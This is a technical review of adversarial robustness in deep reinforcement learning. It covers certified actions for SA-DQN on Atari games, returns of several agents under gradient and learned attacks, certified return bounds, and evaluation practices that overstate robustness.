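At some steps of an Atari game, convex relaxation can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the agent's action. At the training budget, these proofs establish that SA-DQN is robust on two of the four games, but its robustness on RoadRunner remains largely unproven.

### Returns under gradient attacks

Zhang and colleagues attacked both vanilla DQN and SA-DQN with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. They also ran a 50-step version against the agents trained with convex relaxation. The table gives average returns under attack over 50 episodes, except for vanilla DQN on RoadRunner, where the score comes from a 20-episode retest by the developers of Radial.

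| Game | Vanilla DQN | SA-DQN, gradient search | SA-DQN, convex, 10 steps | SA-DQN, convex, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 23.7 | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 56 | 1,006 | 1,232 | 1,235 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 20,402 | 44,732 | 44,678 |

The attacks did not measurably reduce the return of the agents trained with convex relaxation on any game, even with five times as many steps. The agents trained with gradient search kept their full score on Pong but lost 30% of their clean return on Freeway, 19% on BankHeist and 40% on RoadRunner. On screens that the search missed during training, these agents probably still valued their preferred action only slightly above the alternatives.

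Older defenses did much worse. Agents trained with half of their frames under attack scored −21, 0, 9 and 14 on the four games, hardly better than vanilla DQN. Fischer and colleagues had trained agents to imitate a DQN agent, using a certified defense from image classification. Under a weaker four-step attack, those agents scored 18.1 on Pong, 32.5 on Freeway, 191 on BankHeist and 5,754 on RoadRunner. They beat the convex SA-DQN agent only on Freeway.

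### What a certified action proves

Let $a^*$ be the agent's preferred action on the true screen $s$. No attacker within the budget can change it if

$$\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big[Q(\hat{s}, a^*) - Q(\hat{s}, a)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a^*$$

Convex relaxation gives a guaranteed lower bound on the left-hand side. If that bound is positive for every rival action, the preferred action is certified. The action certification rate is the share of steps in the test episodes with a certified action. For the convex SA-DQN agents at 1/255, it was 1.000 on Pong and Freeway, 0.984 on BankHeist and 0.475 on RoadRunner.

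When every action in an episode is certified, an attacker within the perturbation budget can't change the episode. The first action is the same with or without an attack, so the game moves to the same second screen. The action there is certified too, and so on to the end. This holds however the attacker chooses its perturbations, so it applies to PA-AD and SA-RL as well as PGD. On Pong and Freeway, no learned attacker could have lowered the scores in the test episodes without exceeding the budget.

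The proof covers only the screens the agent visited, and another episode could contain an uncertified one. But if 50 independent episodes are all fully certified, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of episodes contain an uncertified action.

A low certification rate is harder to interpret. The SA-DQN agents trained with gradient search had a rate of 0 on all four games, yet the Pong agent didn't lose a point under attack. Relaxation's overestimates can be too large to prove anything about a network trained without it. Training with relaxation reduces these overestimates, so it makes an agent easier to certify as well as steadier. An attacker might be able to change an uncertified action, but the rate alone doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed.

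### Why certified actions don't give a certified return

On BankHeist, 1.6% of the actions were uncertified, or about 16 in an episode of 1,000 decisions. The loss can exceed 1.6% of the return, because one changed action near the start can lose a life or send the agent into a part of the maze that it never visits otherwise. The certification rate along the original route doesn't apply to the screens the agent sees there.

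The averaged version of the smoothness bound doesn't help either, because 1.6% is above the 0.5% at which that bound stops being informative.

A direct approach is to follow every action that the relaxation can't rule out and record the lowest total reward. This requires a simulator that can return to earlier states, and the number of branches grows exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 16 uncertified steps give 65,536 versions of the episode. At RoadRunner's rate, 525 of 1,000 decisions would be uncertified, giving about $10^{158}$ versions before counting any new uncertified steps along the branches.

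The Radial paper uses a calculation that takes less compute because it follows a single branch. At each step, the calculation takes the action with the lowest estimated value among those that relaxation can't rule out. For SA-DQN at 1/255, this gave 21 on Pong, 30 on Freeway, 1,197 on BankHeist and 0 on RoadRunner. An attacker might be unable to reduce the RoadRunner score to 0, because some of the actions on that branch may be impossible to trigger. An attacker might also be able to push the BankHeist score below 1,197, because taking the worst action at each step may not lead to the worst total. Still, the two results show how much more the certificate limits an attacker on BankHeist than on RoadRunner.

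### Guarantees on the return itself

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible to certify an agent's return for most tasks because the environments and rewards are too complex. Later methods certify the return of a different kind of agent, which adds random noise to each observation before acting. A small perturbation then barely changes the distribution of the noisy observations, which limits how much the distribution of returns can change.

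The newest of these methods comes from Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the perturbation has total size $\epsilon$, they bound the total variation distance between the attacked and unattacked observations by

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

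where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, the distance is at most 0.38. If returns range from 0 to 100 and the noisy agent averages 90, its expected return under attack is then at least about 52. Their algorithm looks for a sharper bound by solving a convex optimization problem with sampled returns, and allows for sampling error at 99% confidence.

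Earlier certificates covered only the average return. The new one covers the average return minus a penalty for variability, for users who care more about bad outcomes than good ones. Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially at large budgets, but too much risk aversion made them overcautious and lowered the bounds. The experiments used CartPole, a simulated lunar landing and a machine replacement problem.

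These guarantees don't apply to SA-DQN's setting. They assume a limit on the total perturbation over an episode, whereas the Atari attacker gets a new budget for every pixel at every step. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a screen by one brightness level is a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.33, and doing so for 1,000 steps brings the total to 10.4. Keeping the distance at 0.38 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Earlier work by Kumar and colleagues gives some support for this assumption by showing that an attack spread over an episode can be converted into one that uses its whole budget at the start.

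### PA-AD at the training budget

A learned attacker had the most room to improve on PGD in RoadRunner. Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD and several gradient attacks against the SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. PA-AD's actor normally takes one gradient step, but a robust agent's action is harder to flip, so they gave it and the gradient attacks 30 steps each. They also attacked Radial-DQN (DQN with the Radial penalty), vanilla A2C, and SA-A2C (A2C with the smoothness penalty). All results are for a budget of 1/255.

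| Agent | Game | No attack | Random noise | Strongest gradient attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | RoadRunner | 46,440 | 45,032 | 40,422 | 38,652 |
| SA-DQN | BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,236 | 1,233 | 1,237 |
| Radial-DQN | RoadRunner | 39,102 | 41,584 | 40,572 | 38,214 |
| Radial-DQN | BankHeist | 1,060 | 1,037 | 988 | 999 |
| SA-A2C | BankHeist | 1,029 | 1,054 | 902 | 836 |
| Vanilla A2C | BankHeist | 1,228 | 1,223 | 972 | 436 |

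PA-AD cut SA-DQN's return on RoadRunner by 17%, about six times the sampling error, so the 2020 result of no loss was slightly too favorable. Planning ahead explains little of the difference, because an attack on the preferred action alone cut the return by 13%, and the further drop under PA-AD is within sampling error. Sun and colleagues say this is the same attack Zhang and colleagues used, so the different outcome may come from its settings, such as the step size. On BankHeist, no attack had a noticeable effect.

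The true worst-case return on RoadRunner is thus somewhere between 0, the lowest possible score, and 38,652. Experiments on a much simpler task show why PGD can't raise the lower end of that range. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a vanilla agent to cross a small continuous grid toward a reward while avoiding bombs. Ten-step PGD changed the agent's preferred action in 28% of the states visited but reduced the return only from 4.08 to 4.06. An attacker trained against the same agent reduced it to −18.12. Most of the changes PGD caused were harmless, while the trained attacker had learned which changes would lower the return.

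On the robot tasks, gradient attacks usually overstated the regularized agent's robustness more than the vanilla agent's. The opposite was true for A2C on BankHeist, where the gap between the strongest gradient attack and PA-AD was 44% of clean return for vanilla A2C and only 6% for SA-A2C. A likely reason is that small shifts in a robot's torques can add up over many steps, whereas a game-playing agent that keeps the same action under attack at most steps gives a learned attacker far fewer changes to coordinate.

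Under PA-AD, SA-A2C kept 81% of its clean return, compared with 36% for vanilla A2C. Its return under attack was also within sampling error of the 862 earned by PA-ATLA-A2C, Sun and colleagues' own agent trained against PA-AD. These results don't support their claim that SA-A2C is ineffective under PA-AD. SA-A2C's clean return was 16% lower than vanilla A2C's.

The DQN and A2C rows aren't directly comparable. The SA-DQN agents received a single frame and chose from at most six actions, while the A2C agents played the standard version with four stacked frames and up to 18 actions. The simpler version makes robust training easier because the attacker has fewer pixels to change and fewer wrong actions to push the agent toward.

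### Larger budgets

SA-DQN was trained for a perturbation budget of 1/255, and its certificates don't cover larger budgets. The Radial paper tested SA-DQN with PGD attacks at larger budgets, over 20 episodes per game. The paper's own Radial-DQN agents were also trained at 1/255.

| Game | SA-DQN, 1/255 | SA-DQN, 3/255 | SA-DQN, 5/255 | Radial-DQN, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 21.0 |
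| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,183 |
| RoadRunner | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 23,820 |

An SA-DQN agent's certification rate at one perturbation size is a poor guide to its performance at a larger one. On Pong, the agent had a 100% certification rate at one brightness level but lost nearly every point at five. On BankHeist, the rate at one level was below 100%, yet the agent kept 91% of its clean return at five.

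Sun and colleagues ran PA-AD against SA-DQN only at 1/255. The returns at 3/255 and 5/255 come from a gradient attack, so they are upper estimates of the worst-case return. Sun and colleagues' results for other agents at 3/255 suggest how much lower the worst-case return could be.

| Agent | Game | No attack | Strongest gradient attack, 3/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial-DQN | RoadRunner | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
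| Radial-DQN | BankHeist | 1,060 | 460 | 397 |
| Radial-A3C | RoadRunner | 30,854 | 29,936 | 29,768 |
| Radial-A3C | BankHeist | 847 | 644 | 620 |
| SA-A2C | BankHeist | 1,029 | 786 | 644 |
| Vanilla A2C | BankHeist | 1,228 | 697 | 284 |

At 3/255, Radial-DQN lost almost its whole score on RoadRunner, although PA-AD had barely affected it at 1/255. The choice of gradient attack also mattered a great deal. Radial-DQN earned 23,766 under random noise, but 35,598 under the momentum attack and 39,866 under the critic attack. Testing with only those two attacks would have made the agent look robust.

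The Radial paper reports a much higher return for Radial-DQN on RoadRunner at 3/255, 39,560 under PGD. Its agent seems to be different from the one that Sun and colleagues attacked, since its clean return on BankHeist was 1,350 and theirs was 1,060. It would be worth running PA-AD against the better agent, and against SA-DQN at the same budget.

Radial-A3C, which applies the Radial penalty to the A3C algorithm, was the most robust agent on RoadRunner. Its clean return was lower, but at an attack budget of 3/255 it earned more than 20 times as much as Radial-DQN. On BankHeist at the same budget, SA-A2C earned 644, or 63% of its clean return, while PA-ATLA-A2C, which trains against PA-AD, earned 757. The advantage of training against PA-AD appeared only at this larger budget.

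### Robustness from the decision rule

SA-DQN's robustness comes from how its network is trained. Once trained, it computes one set of Q-values per screen and takes the action with the highest value, as vanilla DQN does. WocaR-RL and CAR-DQN do the same. Pessimistic Q-learning instead tracks which true states are consistent with the observations so far and takes the action with the highest worst-case value over those states.

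Venkatesh and colleagues tested whether that method's protection comes from the trained network or from the rule for choosing actions. They trained Q-functions in two ways and ran each with two rules. Most of the protection came from the choice of rule. On CartPole under random noise, a DQN with no robust training earned 291 when it chose the action with the highest Q-value and 500, the maximum, when it used the worst-case rule.

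The method requires more computation at every decision, about 34 times as much on CartPole, and sometimes makes the agent cautious when there is no attacker. An earlier deep version, by Xiaolin Sun and Zheng, scored 19.9 on Pong and 28.8 on Freeway without an attack, both slightly below SA-DQN's scores. The 2026 experiments include neither SA-DQN nor any Atari game, so they don't show which approach keeps more return under attack. The two approaches might be combined by applying a worst-case rule to SA-DQN's Q-values.

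### Weaknesses outside the budget

A certificate for one brightness level per pixel says nothing about other kinds of change. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared SA-DQN agents with vanilla ones in several ways, some within the usual budget and some outside it. (Korkmaz calls the SA-DQN agents adversarially trained, although they learn from true observations with a penalty.)

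The first comparison stays within the budget. Korkmaz used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the preferred action, and found successful perturbations below 1/255 on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Korkmaz concludes that this attack overcomes the certified defense. The results on RoadRunner and BankHeist don't contradict the certificates, because some of the agents' actions were never certified. On Freeway, a perturbation that changes a certified action would mean an error in the proof or the code. A simpler explanation is that Korkmaz attacked the agent trained with gradient search, which had no certified actions, or attacked screens outside the 2020 test episodes. The paper doesn't give the agents' returns under this attack, so it is unclear whether the changed actions lowered them.

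The perturbations against SA-DQN were concentrated at low spatial frequencies, meaning broad patches that are slightly lighter or darker, while those against vanilla agents varied more from one pixel to the next. Korkmaz infers that SA-DQN may be more sensitive to broad changes in general. The experiment didn't test real changes of that kind, such as different lighting, which would usually exceed one brightness level and so fall outside the threat model.

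Korkmaz used a different threat model, setting one pixel at a time to black, which can change it by up to 255 levels, and measuring how much value the agent lost by its new choice of action, according to its own Q-values. On RoadRunner, the vanilla agent was most sensitive to several rows in a part of the screen that the player can't reach, while the SA-DQN agent was most sensitive to one column elsewhere. On Freeway, the SA-DQN agent's sensitive pixels formed a grid unrelated to where the gameplay takes place. On BankHeist, the two agents had similar patterns. Korkmaz concludes that robust training removes some sensitivities and creates new ones.

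In the same data, the new sensitivities appear to cover much less of the screen. Korkmaz measured their spread by dividing the sum of the pixel scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels are equally sensitive and the rest have no effect, this ratio is $\sqrt{k}$. It fell from 53.7 to 20.5 on Freeway, equivalent to a drop from about 2,900 pixels to 420 out of 7,056. On Pong it fell from 49.8 to 2.0, or from about 2,500 pixels to four. An attacker who can completely change a few pixels would find fewer useful targets on the SA-DQN agent, though the ratio doesn't measure how much damage each one could do.

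In a separate 2021 paper, Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained agents have inaccurate Q-values for actions other than the preferred one. SA-DQN's penalty is a plausible cause, because it pushes the preferred action's Q-value to lead the others by a fixed margin (1, according to Radial's developers) even when the true difference is smaller. If two actions have true values of 5.0 and 4.9, the network can satisfy the penalty only if the errors in its two estimates add up to at least 0.9. Radial's developers also found that SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values during an episode of Freeway.

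These errors occur without an attacker, and they don't affect play as long as the best action keeps the highest Q-value. They matter when an attack or analysis uses the Q-values of the other actions. For instance, they can misdirect the critic attack and make the agent look more robust than it is. Korkmaz's single-pixel scores also depend on these values, so part of the difference between the SA-DQN and vanilla maps may reflect distorted Q-values instead of a real change in what the agents respond to.

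## Evaluation practices that overstated robustness

A worst-attack return depends on which attacks the evaluators ran, how carefully they tuned them, which agent they tested and how they combined the results. Most of the choices below had a good reason, often cost, but each can make an agent look more robust than it is.

### Gradient attacks and the parallel with image classifiers

Earlier evaluations of defenses for image classifiers had this problem too. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Gradient attacks failed against these defenses because the gradients were missing, random or misleading, even though images that fooled the classifiers existed within the perturbation budget. Attacks that worked around the gradients broke six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly.

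Gradient attacks also overstated SA-PPO's robustness, apparently because MAD, one such attack, maximizes the change in the agent's action rather than the harm it causes. Nobody has shown that obfuscated gradients were the reason. If SA-PPO's gradients were useless, PA-AD, which also follows gradients, would fail, while SA-RL would still work. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL to their SA-PPO agent on Walker2d, which earned 997 under PA-AD, 3,356 under SA-RL and 4,833 under MAD. The gradients were therefore usable.

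A gradient attack can be tested by giving it a budget large enough that it should ruin the return of any agent that relies on its observations. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, ran three gradient attacks on a PPO agent in a highway driving simulator, and its return stayed at 1.000 times the clean value under all of them. Its return also didn't change when they added filters that reduced another agent's return in the same simulator by up to 85%. The PPO agent probably takes the same action whatever it observes, so its score doesn't measure resistance to attacks.

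Zhang and colleagues had few alternatives to gradient attacks in 2020 because SA-RL and PA-AD did not exist yet, and they added Robust Sarsa as a stronger test. Gradient attacks remain useful for screening because they take little enough compute to run on every agent.

### Too few attacker settings

A learned attacker has its own training settings, such as its learning rate, and a poor choice produces a weak attacker. Andam and colleagues tested whether settings that work against one agent also work against others. They trained agents with six defenses and attacked each agent with PA-AD under the same 432 combinations of settings. For each agent, they listed the 5% of combinations (about 22) that lowered its return the most.

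The lists of settings were compared by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share 11 settings have a similarity of 11/33, or 0.33. The similarities were low, so an attacker tuned against one defense can easily be a weak test of another.

Their full evaluation therefore searches a large grid for every agent. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200 attackers per agent. The costs in the table come from Andam and colleagues' companion paper.

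| Attack | Settings | Attackers (three per setting) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

A small search easily misses rare but effective attackers. If 2% of attackers can defeat an agent, a random sample of 30 has a 45% chance of including at least one. The chance is 64% for 50 attackers and 98% for 200.

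Andam and colleagues also checked whether random search could replace the grid. They trained Robust Sarsa attackers with 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen settings against a PA-ATLA agent. None of these searches found a stronger attack than the grid did, but the larger ones came close.

Adding attackers has the smaller drawback of understating robustness, because the lowest of many noisy average returns tends to be too low. Suppose 50 attackers are equally strong, each runs for 50 episodes, and returns have a standard deviation of 2,000. The lowest of the 50 averages will be about 640 points below the true value. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack, which would reduce the error to about 220 points even if all 2,328 attackers were equally strong. Running the strongest attackers again on new episodes removes this error.

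The earlier searches were serious for their time, and Sun and colleagues' 50 PA-AD attackers were enough to make the SA-PPO agent on Ant run backwards.

### Trusting one attack

Li and colleagues report a vanilla PPO agent on Hopper with a clean return of 3,081. Its return fell to 823 under PA-AD and to 79 under SA-RL, so a test with PA-AD alone would have overstated its worst-attack return about tenfold. A perfectly trained attacker of either kind would be optimal, so this PA-AD attacker left the return at least 744 points higher than an optimal one would have. Even Robust Sarsa, which assumes no further attack after the current step, did more damage than PA-AD, reducing the return to 756.

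The next table gives the same comparison for every agent that faced all three attacks. The error is an agent's return under one attack minus its lowest return under any of the three. The 2025 tests are from Li and colleagues, and the 2026 tests combine the agents in both papers by Andam and colleagues.

| Only attack used | Largest error, 2025 tests (20 agents) | Largest error, 2026 tests (33 agents) |
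|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 4,204 | 1,064 |
| SA-RL | 2,359 | 3,077 |
| PA-AD | 953 | 2,113 |

Testing an agent with any single attack can overstate its robustness. The two largest overestimates in the 2026 tests come from one PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d, which earned a return of 4,701 under SA-RL and 3,737 under PA-AD but only 1,624 under Robust Sarsa. The agent may have adapted to PA-AD, the attacker it was trained against.

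The most damaging attack also differs between research groups. In the 2025 tests, PA-AD produced the lowest return for 10 of the 20 agents, SA-RL for 7 and Robust Sarsa for 3. In the 2026 tests, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return most often and PA-AD least often. The ranking probably depends as much on how well each group tuned its attackers as on the attacks themselves.

Relying on PA-AD was understandable in 2022. It had an optimality theorem, and it had beaten every other attack on all four SA-PPO agents.

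### Averages that hide the worst attack

Sun and colleagues' results on Walker2d show that averaging over attacks can reverse the ranking of two agents. Across five attacks, SA-PPO averages 3,259 and the ATLA agent with memory and a smoothness penalty averages 3,178. Under PA-AD, the strongest of the five, SA-PPO earns 1,042 and the ATLA agent 1,224. The average weights all five attacks equally, as if the attacker chose one at random, so SA-PPO's 4,867 under random noise counts as much as its result under PA-AD.

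Averaging over attacker settings causes the same problem. Andam and colleagues plotted the returns of five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent had no catastrophic results, but its mean and median returns were both lower than those of an agent that did. They recommend also reporting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the most damaging attackers. For an A3C agent with the SA penalty on Walker2d, the lowest return under Robust Sarsa was 714, the average over the worst 1% of attackers was 750, and the average over the worst 5% was 993.

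Averages over games can also be misleading. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) rescaled scores so that 0 is the lowest and 1 is a vanilla agent's clean score, then averaged them over Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner. At an attack budget of 0.03, or about eight brightness levels, SA-DQN averaged 0.205. It lost every point in Pong and 98% of its score in RoadRunner, so nearly all of that average came from its 20.4 crossings in Freeway. Several other agents scored about 22 in Freeway with or without an attack, as one would expect if they just kept moving forward. SA-DQN may therefore have shown no useful behavior under attack, even though its average was a fifth of normal performance.

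*RoAd-RL* averages return over budgets by measuring the area under the curve of return against budget. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025, and whose return then falls steadily to zero at 0.05, would score 0.75 even though it fails completely at the largest budget.

An average is the right measure when nobody chooses the disturbance, as with a faulty sensor. But it should weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, and giving every attack in a paper equal weight doesn't do that.

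### One agent standing in for a method

Four papers report how SA-PPO did under Robust Sarsa on Walker2d, all with a budget of 0.05:

| Source of the agent | Return under Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 2,168 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 3,808 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 2,775 |
| Andam and colleagues, 2026 | 803 |

SA-PPO's return under the Robust Sarsa attack is 1,640 points higher in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper than in their 2020 paper, although both list the same clean return of 4,487. Changes in the attack may explain part of this difference, since vanilla PPO's return under Robust Sarsa also rose, from 914 to 1,336. Even so, SA-PPO would look 76% more robust to this attack to someone who read only the 2021 paper than to someone who read only the 2020 paper.

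Reporting the median of many training runs is meant to avoid reporting a lucky one, but the runs are often ranked using weaker attacks than those in the final test. Sun, Gao and Weng trained 15 agents with each PPO method and picked a median agent by its clean return and its returns under MAD and Robust Sarsa. They then tested only that agent against SA-RL and PA-AD. An agent that ranks in the middle under the first set of attacks can rank near the top or bottom under the second.

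Andam and colleagues instead report the agent that did best under attack. They use the same attackers to select that agent and to score it, so its score is partly luck. Methods with more candidate agents benefit more from this. The settings they list give 135 combinations for their own method, Advis, but only 24 for SA-PPO if its policy and value networks share a learning rate, or 72 if they don't.

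If agents' scores differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 500 points, the best of 135 agents would on average beat the best of 24 by about 330 points and the best of 72 by about 110. Selection could therefore account for much of Advis's 315-point lead over SA-PPO on HalfCheetah, but it is unlikely to explain the 1,754-point lead on Walker2d.

Both selection rules have a sensible purpose, because running a full set of learned attackers against 15 or 21 agents takes a lot of compute, and a developer who trains several agents would deploy the best one. But the chosen agent needs new attackers for its final test.

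### Reporting only the fraction kept

Li and colleagues use "robustness" to mean the relative change in return under attack. Worst-case training ranks first of their six methods by that measure on both HalfCheetah and Ant, but fifth on both by the return earned under attack. On HalfCheetah, it keeps 76% of its clean return under attack and SA-PPO keeps only 30%, but SA-PPO still earns 364 points more.

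Attacked return divided by clean return is an unstable measure when the clean return is close to zero. In Mohan and colleagues' experiments, a PPO agent that had barely learned to land a simulated spacecraft scored 1.28 to 1.47 times its clean return under three gradient attacks. They warn against reading this as robustness, because small perturbations can help a nearly random policy by accident.

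The fraction does make tasks with different reward scales comparable. Li and colleagues print the returns beside it, so readers can check both.

### Testing only at the training budget

An agent may hold up at the budget it trained for and fail just above it. Andam and colleagues ran Robust Sarsa on Walker2d at the training budget of 0.05 and at two larger ones:

| Agent | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
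| SA-PPO | 803 | 410 | 107 |
| Radial | 543 | 542 | 476 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 |

SA-PPO outperforms Radial at a budget of 0.05 but does worse than Radial at the larger budgets. Advis stays ahead of both, although its return falls by 71%. On HalfCheetah, the two extra budgets in the same experiment are smaller than the training budget, so those results can't show whether performance collapses above it.

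SA-DQN collapses much more sharply on Pong. In Sun, Gao and Weng's tests, the agent still won 21 to 0 under PGD at a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, but its average score fell to −19.4 at 0.02, about five levels.

Testing an agent at the perturbation budget it was designed for is fair, and a shared budget makes papers comparable. But these budgets are conventions that a real attacker has no reason to respect. Unlike a result at a single budget, a plot of return across a range of budgets shows where an agent fails.

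### The same budget for every coordinate

The usual threat model gives every coordinate the same perturbation budget, but the effect of a change that size can vary greatly between coordinates. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant 0.4 to one coordinate at a time for a vanilla PPO agent on Hopper in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*. The agent's return was 3,548 without noise, 3,584 with the torso's angle shifted, and 415 with the torso's angular velocity shifted.

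They propose giving coordinate $i$ in state $s$ its own budget $r_i(s)$. The ideal budgets are as large as possible in total, subject to a limit $\beta$ on the loss of discounted return:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_\nu \big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_\nu)\big] \le \beta$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the clean discounted return and $J(\pi_\nu)$ the return under an attacker $\nu$ that stays within the budgets. Solving this exactly would require knowing which states the agent visits under every possible attack. Chen and colleagues therefore use the states it visits without an attack and add a penalty for large changes in its actions. After further approximations, the solution has a simple form:

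$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

$g_i(s)$ measures how quickly a small change in coordinate $i$ would worsen the agent's action. $M_i(s)$ is large where changes have strong further effects, including large shifts in the action. The constant $\kappa$ (not the regularization weight) is the same for all states and grows with $\beta$. More sensitive coordinates therefore get smaller budgets, and no budget exceeds 2.5.

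The table gives the largest loss of discounted return under four attacks (random noise, critic, MAD and PA-AD), averaged over four training runs. SA-PPO here uses the SGLD solver.

| Task | Vanilla PPO, uniform 0.15 | SA-PPO, uniform 0.15 | Vanilla PPO, $\beta = 40$ | SA-PPO, $\beta = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 168.9 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 30.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 321.2 | 9.7 | 34.2 | 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 162.3 | 50.3 | 105.6 | 128.3 |

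SA-PPO is far ahead of vanilla PPO under uniform budgets, but it loses more on Hopper and Walker2d under the new non-uniform ones. These losses don't show that SA-PPO is less robust to the same attack, because the method fits the budgets to each policy and a steadier agent faces larger perturbations. On Hopper, SA-PPO's budgets were larger than the other agents' in nearly every coordinate, and 7.5% of them reached the cap, which is 33 times the usual budget of 0.075. A fair comparison would apply one set of non-uniform budgets to both agents, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

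The measured loss exceeded the limit $\beta$ in 11 of 48 tests, so $\beta$ isn't a guarantee either. On Walker2d, SA-PPO lost more than three times the limit of 40.

Discounting also makes these losses look small. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns steady rewards and falls after 300 steps loses only 5% of its discounted return, but 70% of its total in a 1,000-step episode. On Hopper with $\beta = 40$, SA-PPO's discounted return falls 12% under attack, while its undiscounted return falls 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198.

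SA-PPO's near-perfect score on Hopper under uniform budgets may overstate its robustness, because other groups found that learned attackers remove most of its undiscounted return at half that budget. Chen and colleagues also trained PA-AD with a single learning rate for only 1 million steps, so their attackers may have been weak.

Uniform budgets have the advantage of being simple and identical for every agent. The non-uniform sets are more useful for finding which sensors a particular agent depends on than for ranking agents.

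### Ignoring the noise in a smoothed agent

Randomized smoothing, the defense behind some certified returns, combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an observation. SA-DQN and SA-PPO don't add this noise, so this mistake doesn't affect their own scores, but it affects comparisons with smoothed agents.

Earlier smoothed agents added noise only at test time, which hurt them badly. In Sun, Gao and Weng's tests, SA-DQN with added noise lost every point of Pong without any attacker. Their own version, S-DQN, trains a second network to remove the noise before a pretrained Q-network sees the screen. It then chooses its action by vote:

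$$\tilde{Q}(s, a) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[a \text{ has the highest } Q \text{ on the cleaned-up version of } s + \delta\big]$$

where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise. If the network prefers "up" on 80 of 100 noisy copies of the screen, the agent moves up.

Wu and colleagues had tested earlier smoothed agents with ordinary PGD, which ignores the noise. The gradient at the noise-free screen can be a poor guide to what the network will do on noisy copies. The smoothed attack fixes this by adding fresh noise before computing each gradient. Sun, Gao and Weng compared the two kinds of attack on S-DQN with a budget of 0.05, over five episodes per result:

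| Game | No attack | PGD | Smoothed PGD | PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Freeway, SA-DQN scores 18.8 crossings under PGD. At the same budget, S-DQN scores 13 more than that under ordinary PGD but 12 fewer under smoothed PGD, so evaluating S-DQN with the wrong attack reverses the comparison. This is the closest parallel to obfuscated gradients in these experiments, because the defense's own randomness misdirects the attack.

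S-PPO, the version for continuous control, takes the median of the network's outputs over noisy observations, both in training and at test time. Sun, Gao and Weng found no significant difference between ordinary and smoothed attacks on S-PPO and used the ordinary ones. Averaged over Hopper and Walker2d, S-PPO with the SA penalty had a rescaled clean score of 0.840 and a worst score under attack of 0.604, compared with 0.800 and 0.266 for SA-PPO. Adding noise to SA-PPO only at test time left its worst score almost unchanged, at 0.259. Each worst score is the lowest across attacks after averaging the two tasks, which understates the loss if different attacks are strongest on different tasks.

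*RoAd-RL* has a similar weakness in its tests of observation filters. Its attacks have access to the policy but not to the filter. Averaging the last three observations raised an SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, but an attacker who knew about the averaging might undo some of that gain.

A score under an attack that ignores the defense, such as ordinary PGD, is evidence only about attackers who don't know about the defense. An evaluator can still defend ordinary PGD as a common test for all agents, and a smoothed agent's certificate holds whatever attack the evaluator runs.

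### Two software libraries

Andam and colleagues' library, advrl, has the tools to run most of the tests above on continuous control. It can train agents with vanilla PPO, SA-PPO, Radial, WocaR-RL, ATLA, PA-ATLA and Advis, and attack them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. Each method has its own file, so an error like the wrongly scaled SGLD noise is less likely to spread to other methods.

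The library also works with current versions of the simulator. It saves the network's weights with the statistics used to normalize observations, so another group can attack the same agent with the same budget. For each attack, it records the random seeds and the return of every episode. Andam and colleagues plan to add automatic tuning of attackers. Their experiments don't cover DQN or Atari.

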